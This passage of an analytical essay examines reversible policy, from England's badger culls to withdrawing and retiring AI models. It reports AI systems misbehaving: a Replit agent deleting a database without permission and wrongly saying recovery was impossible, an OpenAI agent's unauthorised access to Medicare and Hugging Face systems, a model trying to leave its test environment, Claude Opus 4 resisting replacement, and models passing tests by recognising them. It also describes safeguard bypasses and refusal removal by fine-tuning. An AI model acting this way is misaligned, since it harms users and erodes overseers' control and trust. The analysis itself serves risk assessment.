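Farmers' groups began culling badgers under government licence in 2013. These culls covered far more land than the trial but provided weaker evidence, because the areas were not chosen at random. Three analyses found less tuberculosis in cattle in culled areas, and a fourth found no effect. Culling eventually covered so much of the worst-affected parts of England that few similar unculled areas remained for comparison.

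The government also changed how it tested cattle during the same period. Godfray and colleagues say the measures together reduced breakdowns, but that it is statistically impossible to separate the effect of culling from that of the other measures, especially a more sensitive blood test. They think culling probably contributed, partly because genetic studies show that badgers infect cattle. How often they do so varies by place. Badgers infected cattle about ten times as often as cattle infected badgers at one site in Gloucestershire, but less often at a site in Northern Ireland.

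Better testing can also make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose 1,000 herds are infected and the usual test identifies 600 of them. If the number of infected herds fell to 800 but a better test identified 80% of them, the official count would rise to 640. Godfray and colleagues recommend a more sensitive test in the worst-affected areas and warn policymakers to expect such a rise.

### Culling or vaccination

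Since 2010, people in England have also been able to trap badgers, inject them with a vaccine and let them go. Culling removes infected animals quickly, whereas vaccination works gradually by protecting healthy ones. *A simulation model to predict the most efficient way to utilise operational* explains that vaccination leaves badgers' social groups intact, so it should avoid the extra movement that seems to have harmed neighbouring herds.

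Vaccination is also easier to reverse than culling. If vaccination stops, protection fades as vaccinated badgers die and unvaccinated cubs replace them. If culling stops, the population has to recover, and the deaths of the culled badgers can't be reversed. Robertson and Benton (2026) report in *Vaccinating wild badgers against bovine tuberculosis* that, in government vaccination work, traps caught a badger 49% of the time where nobody had culled, compared with 25% one year after a cull and 34% after four years. That suggests partial recovery, though trapping success also depends on other things.

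Vaccinating badgers is expensive, however. In 2023, the direct cost of government vaccination ranged from about £500 per km² where badgers were scarce to £1,909 per km² where they were common. A farmer-led project in East Sussex cost £2.27 million over five years and gave 2,855 doses, or about £795 per dose including management.

A breakdown costs an average of £23,000 per herd. At £1,909 per km², vaccinating 100 km² every year would have to prevent about eight breakdowns a year to pay for itself. The badger trial's areas had only nine or ten confirmed breakdowns a year, so vaccination would have to prevent nearly all of them. At £500 per km², preventing two or three would be enough. These figures leave out unconfirmed breakdowns and any protection that lasts beyond the year, but they support Robertson and Benton's view that vaccination should be limited to places where badgers are an important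 source of infection.

The effect of vaccinating badgers on tuberculosis in cattle is even harder to measure than that of culling. Field trials suggest that the vaccine's efficacy in badgers is roughly 50–80%, but nobody has run a large trial in England of whether it reduces the disease in cattle. If the true reduction were 10%, a trial would need about 35 pairs of areas to detect it as reliably as the badger culling trial could detect an 18.7% reduction with ten pairs.

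In most circumstances, Irish herds did no worse where vaccination replaced continued culling. This is encouraging only if culling works, because vaccination could also match culling if both had little effect on cattle.

### Whether governments use the power to stop

The government in office when the trial's results came out decided not to cull. The government elected in 2010 reversed that decision, and culling began in 2013. In 2020 the government committed to phasing it out, and in 2024 a newly elected government promised to end it by 2029. These changes came while the statistical argument remained unsettled, so elections and public opinion seem to have mattered at least as much as new results.

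The last 20 culling licences in the high-risk and neighbouring areas expired in January 2026, according to Defra's *Badger Culling Policy in England* (2026). Only one licence then remained, in Cumbria, and culling under it has also ended. In November 2026, the government adopted a strategy to eradicate bovine TB by 2038. Defra's *Government bid to make England TB-free by 2038* (2026) lists more blood testing, badger vaccination in priority areas and a cattle vaccine, which the government hopes to introduce by 2030.

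New breakdowns in England fell by about a fifth over the latest year, but cattle slaughter in the high-risk area rose by 4%, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026). It is too early to tell from either figure whether ending the cull was right. If the benefits of culling last for years, as they seemed to after the trial, any harm from stopping will take years to appear.

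The decision to stop culling badgers is also reversible. The campaign group Born Free fears that the new strategy leaves room for lethal control in "exceptional circumstances". The National Farmers' Union wants to keep the option of targeted culling (Vet Times, *Vet group backs bTB strategy amid badger divide*, 2026).

About five years passed between the commitment to phase out culling and the final cull in 2025. Delays like this reduce the value of a reversible policy. In the earlier model with a detection rate of 0.5, the reversible option was worth 61.8 units because managers stopped as soon as they noticed harm. It would be worth 45.5 if ending the policy took another five years on average, and 20.9 if it took another 20, hardly more than the 20 from committing permanently. Laws that parliaments can repeal but rarely do are therefore close to irreversible, even if everyone can see their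 effects.

Counting the old laws still in force overstates their persistence, because some of them would have passed later anyway. A better method is to compare proposals that narrowly passed in a referendum with proposals that narrowly failed. If a few votes decided the result, the two groups should be similar in other ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the narrow winners are in force 40 years later, and that 25% of the narrow losers have since become law. Winning the vote then raised the chance of having the policy by 35 percentage points, and about 25% of the winners would probably be in force even if they had lost.

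Even a large difference would not show that legislators had failed to correct mistakes, since people may keep a law because it works. Close votes also tend to involve contested questions, and a measure passed by referendum may be harder to repeal than an ordinary law or a ministry's licensing policy. The results would therefore be at best a rough guide to how long a policy like the badger cull would last.

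### Sunset clauses, staged roll-outs and stopping rules

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they don't have to agree on repeal. Its value depends on whether they can tell good laws from bad. In the model, a policy is worth 20.9 units if repeal takes 20 years after someone notices harm. The same policy is worth 51.7 if it expires every four years and legislators renew it unless they have noticed harm. That falls to 18.9 if one in five of those renewals fails because of a crowded timetable or a political quarrel. The sunset clause is worse than slow repeal once more than about 18% of these renewals fail.

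The badger licences worked in a similar way. Each lasted four years, with an annual review, but culling in an area did not necessarily end when the licence expired, because after four years of intensive culling farmers could apply for a supplementary licence to continue. Ministers still had to decide to allow no more licences, but the time limit made that decision easier to carry out because they could let the existing licences run out.

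Staged roll-outs introduce a policy in some places before others, which limits the damage from a mistake and lets managers use early results in later areas. The badger cull expanded in stages, but the areas that started early were not chosen at random and differed from those that waited. If the government had drawn lots among areas that were ready to start, the late starters would have provided a fair comparison until their own culls began. Such a comparison detects only effects that appear before the last areas join, and it still has the usual limits of pilots.

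A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a policy or trial. Without one, people can explain away bad news or react to a chance result. If researchers test accumulating data five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Testing at about the 1.6% level each time brings it back to 5%.

Monitoring led to the end of reactive culling in 2003. The statisticians had planned their analyses before collecting data on breakdowns, and an independent auditor checked their work. These precautions made it harder to choose a method because it gave a convenient answer, but they did not guarantee that the method was good. Torgerson and colleagues point out that the auditor had recommended an analysis with at least as many unknowns as data points. Such an analysis would fit any results perfectly, so it could not test whether culling had an effect.

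### Why adaptive management is rare

Adaptive management means changing a policy as monitoring results arrive, and choosing actions partly to learn from them. Williams and Brown (2013) report in *Adaptive Management* that there were still relatively few successes after 40 years of attempts. They blame managers as well as a lack of money. Many managers think that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent, or believe they already know what to do and would rather spend the monitoring budget on action. Others collect data every year and call this adaptive management, even though no result would change what they do.

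Monitoring also has to continue long after the first announcement, when other projects are competing for the money. In February 2025, when the cull had only one season left, the government began England's first national badger survey in more than a decade. Godfray and colleagues report that a new system for tracing cattle, due in October 2024, was delayed until at least summer 2026. Overlapping laws and frequent, detailed consultations also make it hard to respond quickly to new evidence. Godfray and colleagues suggest consulting people on the overall strategy and the principles for changing it, so that officials can make smaller decisions faster.

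Duck hunting regulation in North America is one of the successes of adaptive management. Each year, the US Fish and Wildlife Service chooses among three sets of hunting rules and a closed season. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, explain that the agency uses four models, which make different assumptions about how hunting affects survival and how crowding affects breeding. After each season, the models that predicted the duck population best get more weight in the next decision. The agency has to set rules every year, so nobody has to campaign to change them, and it can check its predictions within months.

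Even there, managers could not settle what the programme was for by collecting better data. Its formal goal was to maximise the long-term harvest, but managers have come to care more about whether hunters are satisfied and keep taking part. Williams and Brown recommend periodically reviewing a programme's goals as well as its methods. Anyone reviewing the goals of badger culling would have to consider how many badger deaths are acceptable to prevent one herd breakdown, which nobody can determine from a trial.

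Williams and Brown accept that adaptive management is the wrong approach where effective monitoring is impossible or results cannot influence decisions. Even then, they advise managers to stay flexible enough to change course when the need becomes obvious.

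## What can be undone after an AI system is deployed

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but how much that restores depends on what people have done with the model in the meantime. Translators at a publishing house who use it to check an occasional phrase can go back to their dictionaries, but if the publisher has dismissed its translators, switching off the model does not bring them back. A deployment like the latter can be called "invasive", meaning that it changes its surroundings so much that switching off the system no longer restores the earlier state. This is not an established term, and deployments can be more or less invasive.

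How much can be undone also depends on who holds the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone can then copy and run the model.

| Form of deployment | What withdrawal restores | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
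| Internal trial | Almost everything, if the system stayed in its test environment | Work that staff did with it |
| Limited hosted access | The provider's control of the model | What the chosen users found or saved |
| General hosted access | The provider's control of the model | Data that users sent, imitations, users' dependence |
| Agents acting on outside systems | Files and records with backups | Completed payments, sent messages |
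| Deep integration into an organisation | Little of the old way of working | Lost skills, software that no longer works |
| Open-weight release | Very little | Every downloaded copy |

The order runs roughly from most to least reversible, but there are exceptions. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can do something permanent in its first minute, even in an internal trial.

### Internal trials and limited access

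If a model stays in its test environment during an internal trial, developers can end the trial and delete the model with little changed outside the company. But a model may not always stay there. Pierre Stock, vice-president of science at the French AI company Mistral, said that its new model, Large 4, had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. If the model had reached other companies' computers, ending the trial would not have reversed what it did there.

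With limited hosted access, a provider lets a few chosen outsiders use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave a small number of partners access to Claude Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. With so few users, a provider can contact each of them when it withdraws a model, but it can't take back what they learned. Suppose a partner has found 50 flaws in its software and repaired 30 by the time the model is withdrawn. The repairs stay in place, but the partner still has a list of 20 unrepaired flaws that an attacker could steal and exploit.

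### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they logged in (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was disabled.

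The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension was like a false alarm that ends a beneficial programme, because customers lost the product while attackers could still get the same help from other models. Anthropic has a stake in this question, though it reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

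When the product came back, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to an older model. A programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging on 10 June may have had worse service in July.

Some effects of the deployment remained during the suspension. Anthropic requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. Confidential code that a customer sent on 11 June could therefore have stayed on the company's servers into July, while nobody could use the model. The Amazon researchers also still knew about the vulnerabilities.

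Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have reorganised their work around it. The case is good evidence of how fast a provider can withdraw a model, but weak evidence of how much a withdrawal would disrupt customers after a year of use.

### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so people had had much longer to get used to it. The company removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that users complained and that chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return on 12 August. It became a default option for paying users only. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

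For some people, getting the model back undid most of the damage. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts about the removal, describes users who had carefully tuned their working systems to GPT-4o and lost it without warning. Others had a more personal loss, with about 27% of the posts expressing an attachment to the model, such as companionship, and 6.3% expressing both attachment and practical dependence. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and found that nearly 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance, including how far a provider's power to change its models should go. Both collections include only people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

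The second removal was permanent, at least for ChatGPT users. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). One of its reasons was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That may have been about 100,000 people (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The percentage understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

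Some users tried to use GPT-4o to train their own versions of it. They could do this because OpenAI had left GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Imitations of a hosted model can therefore remain after the provider withdraws it, even if the provider never released the weights.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that losing the model could make users grieve as they would for a lost friend. Such users may end up worse off than if they had never had the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The provider can still switch the model off, but it loses more goodwill by doing so. In August 2025, users' pressure to bring the model back worked within a week. Users attached to a model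 that was slowly harming them might press just as hard to keep it.

### Agents that act on other systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing records or sending payments. Switching it off stops further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission. Replit had saved copies of earlier states, so he got the data back. But according to a Replit spokesman in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent's message to him that recovery was impossible was wrong. A user who believed that message might not have tried to restore the data, even though the deletion was fully reversible.

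Backups work less well when mistakes are found late. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a day to a customer database, two of which are wrong, and staff notice after three days. Restoring the old copy would remove the 6 wrong changes but also 2,994 correct ones. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks to an ordinary script that can also create an "undo file", a record of the original state or of the steps needed to restore it. With such a file, staff could reverse only the 6 mistakes.

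Restoring a backup can't reverse an action's effects outside the company's own systems. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, warns that bank transfers and other actions beyond a company's control are harder to undo. It is better to delay such actions than to try to reverse them. CJ Combs, a consultant, had one client's scheduling agent ask for confirmation before booking a meeting. For another client, he put new records into a temporary store where an employee could catch errors. Both checks take staff time, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions the company can't undo.

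### Building an organisation around a model

When an organisation integrates a model deeply, its software sends the model requests all day and its staff stop doing the work themselves. Withdrawing the model then breaks parts of the organisation's operations that the provider never touched. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to disable or reroute any connection to the suspended models and to check whether their suppliers might still be sending requests to them. A company that never bought access to a model can still depend on it, because the software the company uses may call the model in the background.

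Ordinary retirement is less abrupt but happens regularly. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for example, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. For most newer models, it gives an earliest expected retirement date about a year after release. If a company spends $50,000 on testing and adapting its software each time a model is retired, and this happens every 15 months, retirements add $40,000 a year to the cost of using these models. Software can also break while its model stays available. In October 2026, a new version of Anthropic's API dropped three settings, and requests that include them now return an error.

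Skills are harder to replace than software. Suppose 20 clerks at an insurer know how to assess claims by hand, 15% of them leave each year, and nobody trains successors because a model does the work. After five years, about nine remain, all out of practice. The insurer could preserve the skill by having clerks assess one claim in 20 by hand, but it would have to pay for this every year, and the spending can easily look wasteful while the model works.

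### When a small trial can't show the gain

These costs are a reason to start small, but a small trial will miss the gains that appear only after an organisation has changed how it works.

Suppose each claim at the insurer passes through five departments, and each department sends its finished claims on in the evening, so a claim takes five days. If one department gets an AI system that assesses a claim in an hour, the claim still waits there until evening, and the customer still waits five days. If all five departments use the system and pass claims on immediately, the customer waits five hours. In a trial in one department, managers could see that the clerks had time to spare, but they would find no reduction in the customer's wait, however well they measured it.

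Invented figures show what the insurer should do. Full integration costs 60 units and has a 40% chance of working, in which case it brings 200. If it fails, going back to the old way of working costs another 20. The expected value is

0.4 × 200 − 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 8

so the insurer should go ahead. A trial in one department would have the same result whether or not full integration would work, so paying for one would be a waste, and treating its result as bad news would be worse. The answer changes if many skills are lost along the way. If going back cost 60 units instead of 20, the expected value would be −16, and the insurer would need at least a 46% chance of success instead of 36%.

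If the insurer has ten similar branches, it can do better by integrating one of them completely. Assume that this reveals whether the change works everywhere and that the delay costs nothing. The plan is then worth

0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (200 − 60) = 51.2

or more than six times as much as converting every branch at once. A trial in one branch includes all five departments, so it can show the gain, and if it fails only a tenth of the clerks have lost their practice. Not every organisation has a part that it can convert separately. If all branches share one computer system, the insurer has to rely on its prior or on the results of other companies that have made the change.

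Anyone selling an AI system can say that its benefits appear only at full scale, and no small trial can disprove this. Managers should therefore ask for a specific reason they can check, such as claim forms sitting in a tray until evening.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 October. It published them on 29 October and said the released version improved on the preview after tests with governments and companies, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. During the 23 days of the preview, Mistral could still have decided not to publish the weights. Now it could delete the files from Hugging Face, the website that hosts them, which would stop new downloads there but would not affect anyone who already had a copy.

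The model is much easier to copy than to run. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At two bytes each, they would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but all of Mistral's examples run the model on eight graphics processors. The licence allows people to train the model further and use it commercially, though a company needs a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. Mistral can sue a company for breaking those terms, but it cannot recall an anonymous copy.

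### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights see it as an advantage that nobody can recall the weights. A hospital or government office that runs its own copy can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. The Fable 5 order cut off customers around the world on a Friday evening, and users of GPT-4o twice lost the model they relied on. Stock told CNA that he would not be comfortable in a world without open weights.

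Organisations that run their own copy of a model can set their own rules for it. This can help defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can repair it, which may mean writing an attack that a hosted model refuses to write. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral claims that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, while leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues that attackers get round those refusals, so the refusals mostly hold back defenders. Researchers also benefit, because a published model stays available for comparison. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring its models.

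The case against releasing the weights also starts from the fact that, as Stock accepts, "it's impossible to contain access" once a model is out. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and the skills behind its Cybench result are as useful to a criminal as to a defender. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but if each rewording of a request had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can notice a customer who keeps trying, but not someone running a private copy. People who have the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

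Opponents of open-weight release can also cite Fable 5. When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in it, Anthropic built a new classifier and put it between every user and the model. Mistral could publish a safer version of its open-weight model Large 4, but anyone who wanted to misuse the old version would not install the update. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to find problems in testing before release that a hosted provider could still correct afterwards.

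The power to withdraw a model is worth less if its provider is slow to use it. Suppose a model stays useful for three years, and open weights give users 2 units a year more benefit than hosted access, or 6 in total. There is a 20% chance that criminals find a way to misuse the model that does 20 units of harm a year. With open weights, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 × 3 = 12 units. If a host would block the misuse after three months, the expected harm from hosted access is 1 unit, so publishing the weights would add 11 units of harm for 6 units of benefit. If the host took two years to notice, the expected harm from hosted access would be 8 units, and publishing would add only 4, which is less than the benefit.

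The comparison also changes if criminals already have something similar. If three-quarters of the misuse would happen anyway with other open models, publishing adds 2.75 units of harm in the first case, which is less than the 6 units of benefit. There is some support for this argument in Mistral's case, since the company acknowledges that Chinese open-weight models score higher than its own on a general index of ability. The argument is weakest for a developer whose model is well ahead of every open one, because releasing it would give criminals something new. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to the systems they have that are most capable at cybersecurity.

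### Keeping or deleting retired models

A developer that retires a hosted model can keep the weights or delete them, and only deletion is irreversible. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes this as a way to avoid permanently ruling out future options.

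Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model in service. At an illustrative $25 per terabyte a month, storing a two-terabyte model costs $600 a year. Running eight graphics processors day and night at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year, and a popular model needs many more than eight. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer.

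When a company retires a model but stores it, users lose access until the company decides to run it again. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains no commitment to do the same for other models.

Some reasons for preserving models involve questions nobody can answer yet. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when it had no other option, it sometimes acted in ways its developers considered misaligned. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to behave this way if retirement is less final. It also thinks models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons. The Decoder reports that critics worry that such gestures humanise AI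 models and that philosophical caution is getting harder to tell from marketing. But a developer who doubts that models have any moral status can still pay $600 a year for preservation in case that doubt is wrong or researchers want to study the model later.

The best argument for deletion is that someone might steal the weights, which would have much the same effect as an open-weight release. If the chance of theft were 0.5% a year, it would add up to about 10% over 20 years. Theft of an old model that is weaker than those already free to download would do little harm, so the developer should keep the weights. If a model could help people carry out serious attacks, the developer has to weigh deletion against the risk of theft, neither of which it could reverse.

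## Learning about harms from AI that are hard to see

A provider that can withdraw an AI model still has to find out that the model is doing harm. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and found out within days that the new version was harmfully sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff began the roll-out on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday they could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it didn't undo anything people had done on the new version's advice.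 Still, the whole episode lasted about five days, and few of the reversals in other fields have been nearly as fast.

### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

Before the launch, most of OpenAI's checks had looked good. Automated tests covered personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to a new version and an old one, and those users seemed to like it.

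Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped, because people often like being agreed with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of good updates and 90% of sycophantic ones do well in such a test. If an update has a 70% chance of being good before the test, doing well lowers that chance to 67%. Approval was a poor proxy for users' welfare, just as body condition was for the wild horses' welfare.

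Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they also feel uneasy about good updates. Suppose they feel uneasy about 40% of bad updates. If they also feel uneasy about 10% of good ones, their unease lowers the chance that an update is good from 70% to 37%. If they feel uneasy about 30% of good ones, the chance falls only to 64%. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. To do that well, it would need to record how often its testers' unease turns out to be justified.

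The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have shown this, and testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even six changes have 57 combinations of two or more.

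*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, copies OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone the model encourages to quit a job may rate the reply highly but regret the decision six months later. The post also links to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how chatbots affect people psychologically and socially. So the company had been studying such effects, but it had not yet included its research on emotional reliance in its launch checks.

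In the earlier model, noticing harm within three days corresponds to a detection rate of more than 100 a year, compared with at most 0.5 in that model's examples. The rate was so high because the change was large enough for people to see in a few conversations. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If five updates each made a model slightly more agreeable, comparing each version with the one before might never reveal the change, but comparing the fifth with the original would be more likely to.

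### Finding the Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model, so it could have stopped the run at any moment, but it did not know it had a reason to.

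Documents that the government later gave to parliament show how long each stage took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, uses for security tips from the public. The agency's security staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister announced the incident on 24 September.

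OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the Australian government, and the public learned of it 14 days after that. Withdrawing the agent would not have shortened the 29-day delay. During that time, OpenAI knew of a weakness in the portal that the portal's owner could not repair because it had not been told, and someone else could have found it.

The agency that ran the portal had not noticed the intrusion either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation would also cover why its systems had failed to detect it. The portal held statistics on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Without stolen records turning up elsewhere or patients complaining, the incident could easily have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not searched its own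 logs.

It searched them because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in a different incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, would monitor training more closely and would report breaches immediately. Kwon also supported making such reports mandatory.

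A small trial cannot rule out very rare behaviour, however carefully people watch it. If one run in 100 million leads to unauthorised access, a developer that examined a random million runs would have only a 1% chance of finding a case, while two billion runs would contain about 20. Developers can find such cases by keeping complete records and searching them later, but only after the harm has happened.

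### When a model can recognise a test

Testing before release is also less reliable if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere, and a harmful model could pass by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

The loss of power is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is harmful, a test catches 90% of the harmful models that don't recognise it, and safe models never fail. The chance that a model which has passed is harmful then depends on how often harmful models recognise the test:

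| Share of harmful models that recognise the test | Share of harmful models that the test catches | Chance that a model which passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 19% |
| 90% | 9% | 28% |

In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. As with searches for surviving pests, repeating the test helps much only if the chance of recognition is independent each time. If a harmful model had an independent 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would reduce the chance that the model is harmful to about 0.1%. But if half of all harmful models recognise every test, perhaps because all the tests share the same artificial style, ten passes reduce it only to 18%, and a hundred would reduce it no further.

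Developers may not know how often a model recognises their tests. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, they can look for remarks that a situation seems artificial. Such a remark is good evidence that the model recognised the test. But the written reasoning may leave things out, so the absence of a remark is weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

Recognizing a test can also cause false alarms, because a model might do something in an obviously fictional scenario that it would not do in earnest. Claude Opus 4 acted against its developers' wishes in invented stories about its own replacement, which showed that it could behave this way but not how often it would in a real office. More realistic tests reduce both errors. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but any harm it finds has already happened.

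### Training a model towards misuse before releasing it

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two models towards misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

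The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing who could retrain the model but could not build one as good from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with requests it was supposed to refuse. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They would therefore have learned very little about the risk by testing only whether the released version refused. They then trained the model further in each field, using OpenAI's own methods.

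OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four external tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model.

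In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, and without hints neither could complete any exercise simulating an attack on a whole network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded from the results that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field.

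This was a much better test than asking the released model a list of forbidden questions. Rewarding a model for success should also weaken any tendency to underperform in tests. The comparison with other open models probably erred on the side of caution, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so their worst-case abilities may be higher than their scores. But OpenAI was testing its own product and used the results in deciding whether to release it. Many of the scores were also uncertain by several percentage points.

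A more basic limit is that the test could use only the methods available in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data in some areas, and that more elaborate software around the model might improve its performance. In cybersecurity, many of the model's failures had little to do with the subject and came instead from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Later software might compensate for some of these weaknesses without changes to the model's weights.

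Suppose a model passes its test, but each year there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a method that makes it dangerous. Over five years, the chance of this happening at least once is 41%. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the test when a new method appears and withdraw the model if it fails. After an open-weight release, the developer can still repeat the test and warn people, but it can't withdraw the model.

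Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases scored three points above the last, every developer could say its model added little, even though the best open model had gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues mention this problem and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. They also think even small open models may eventually reach the High level.

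### Two economic models of adoption

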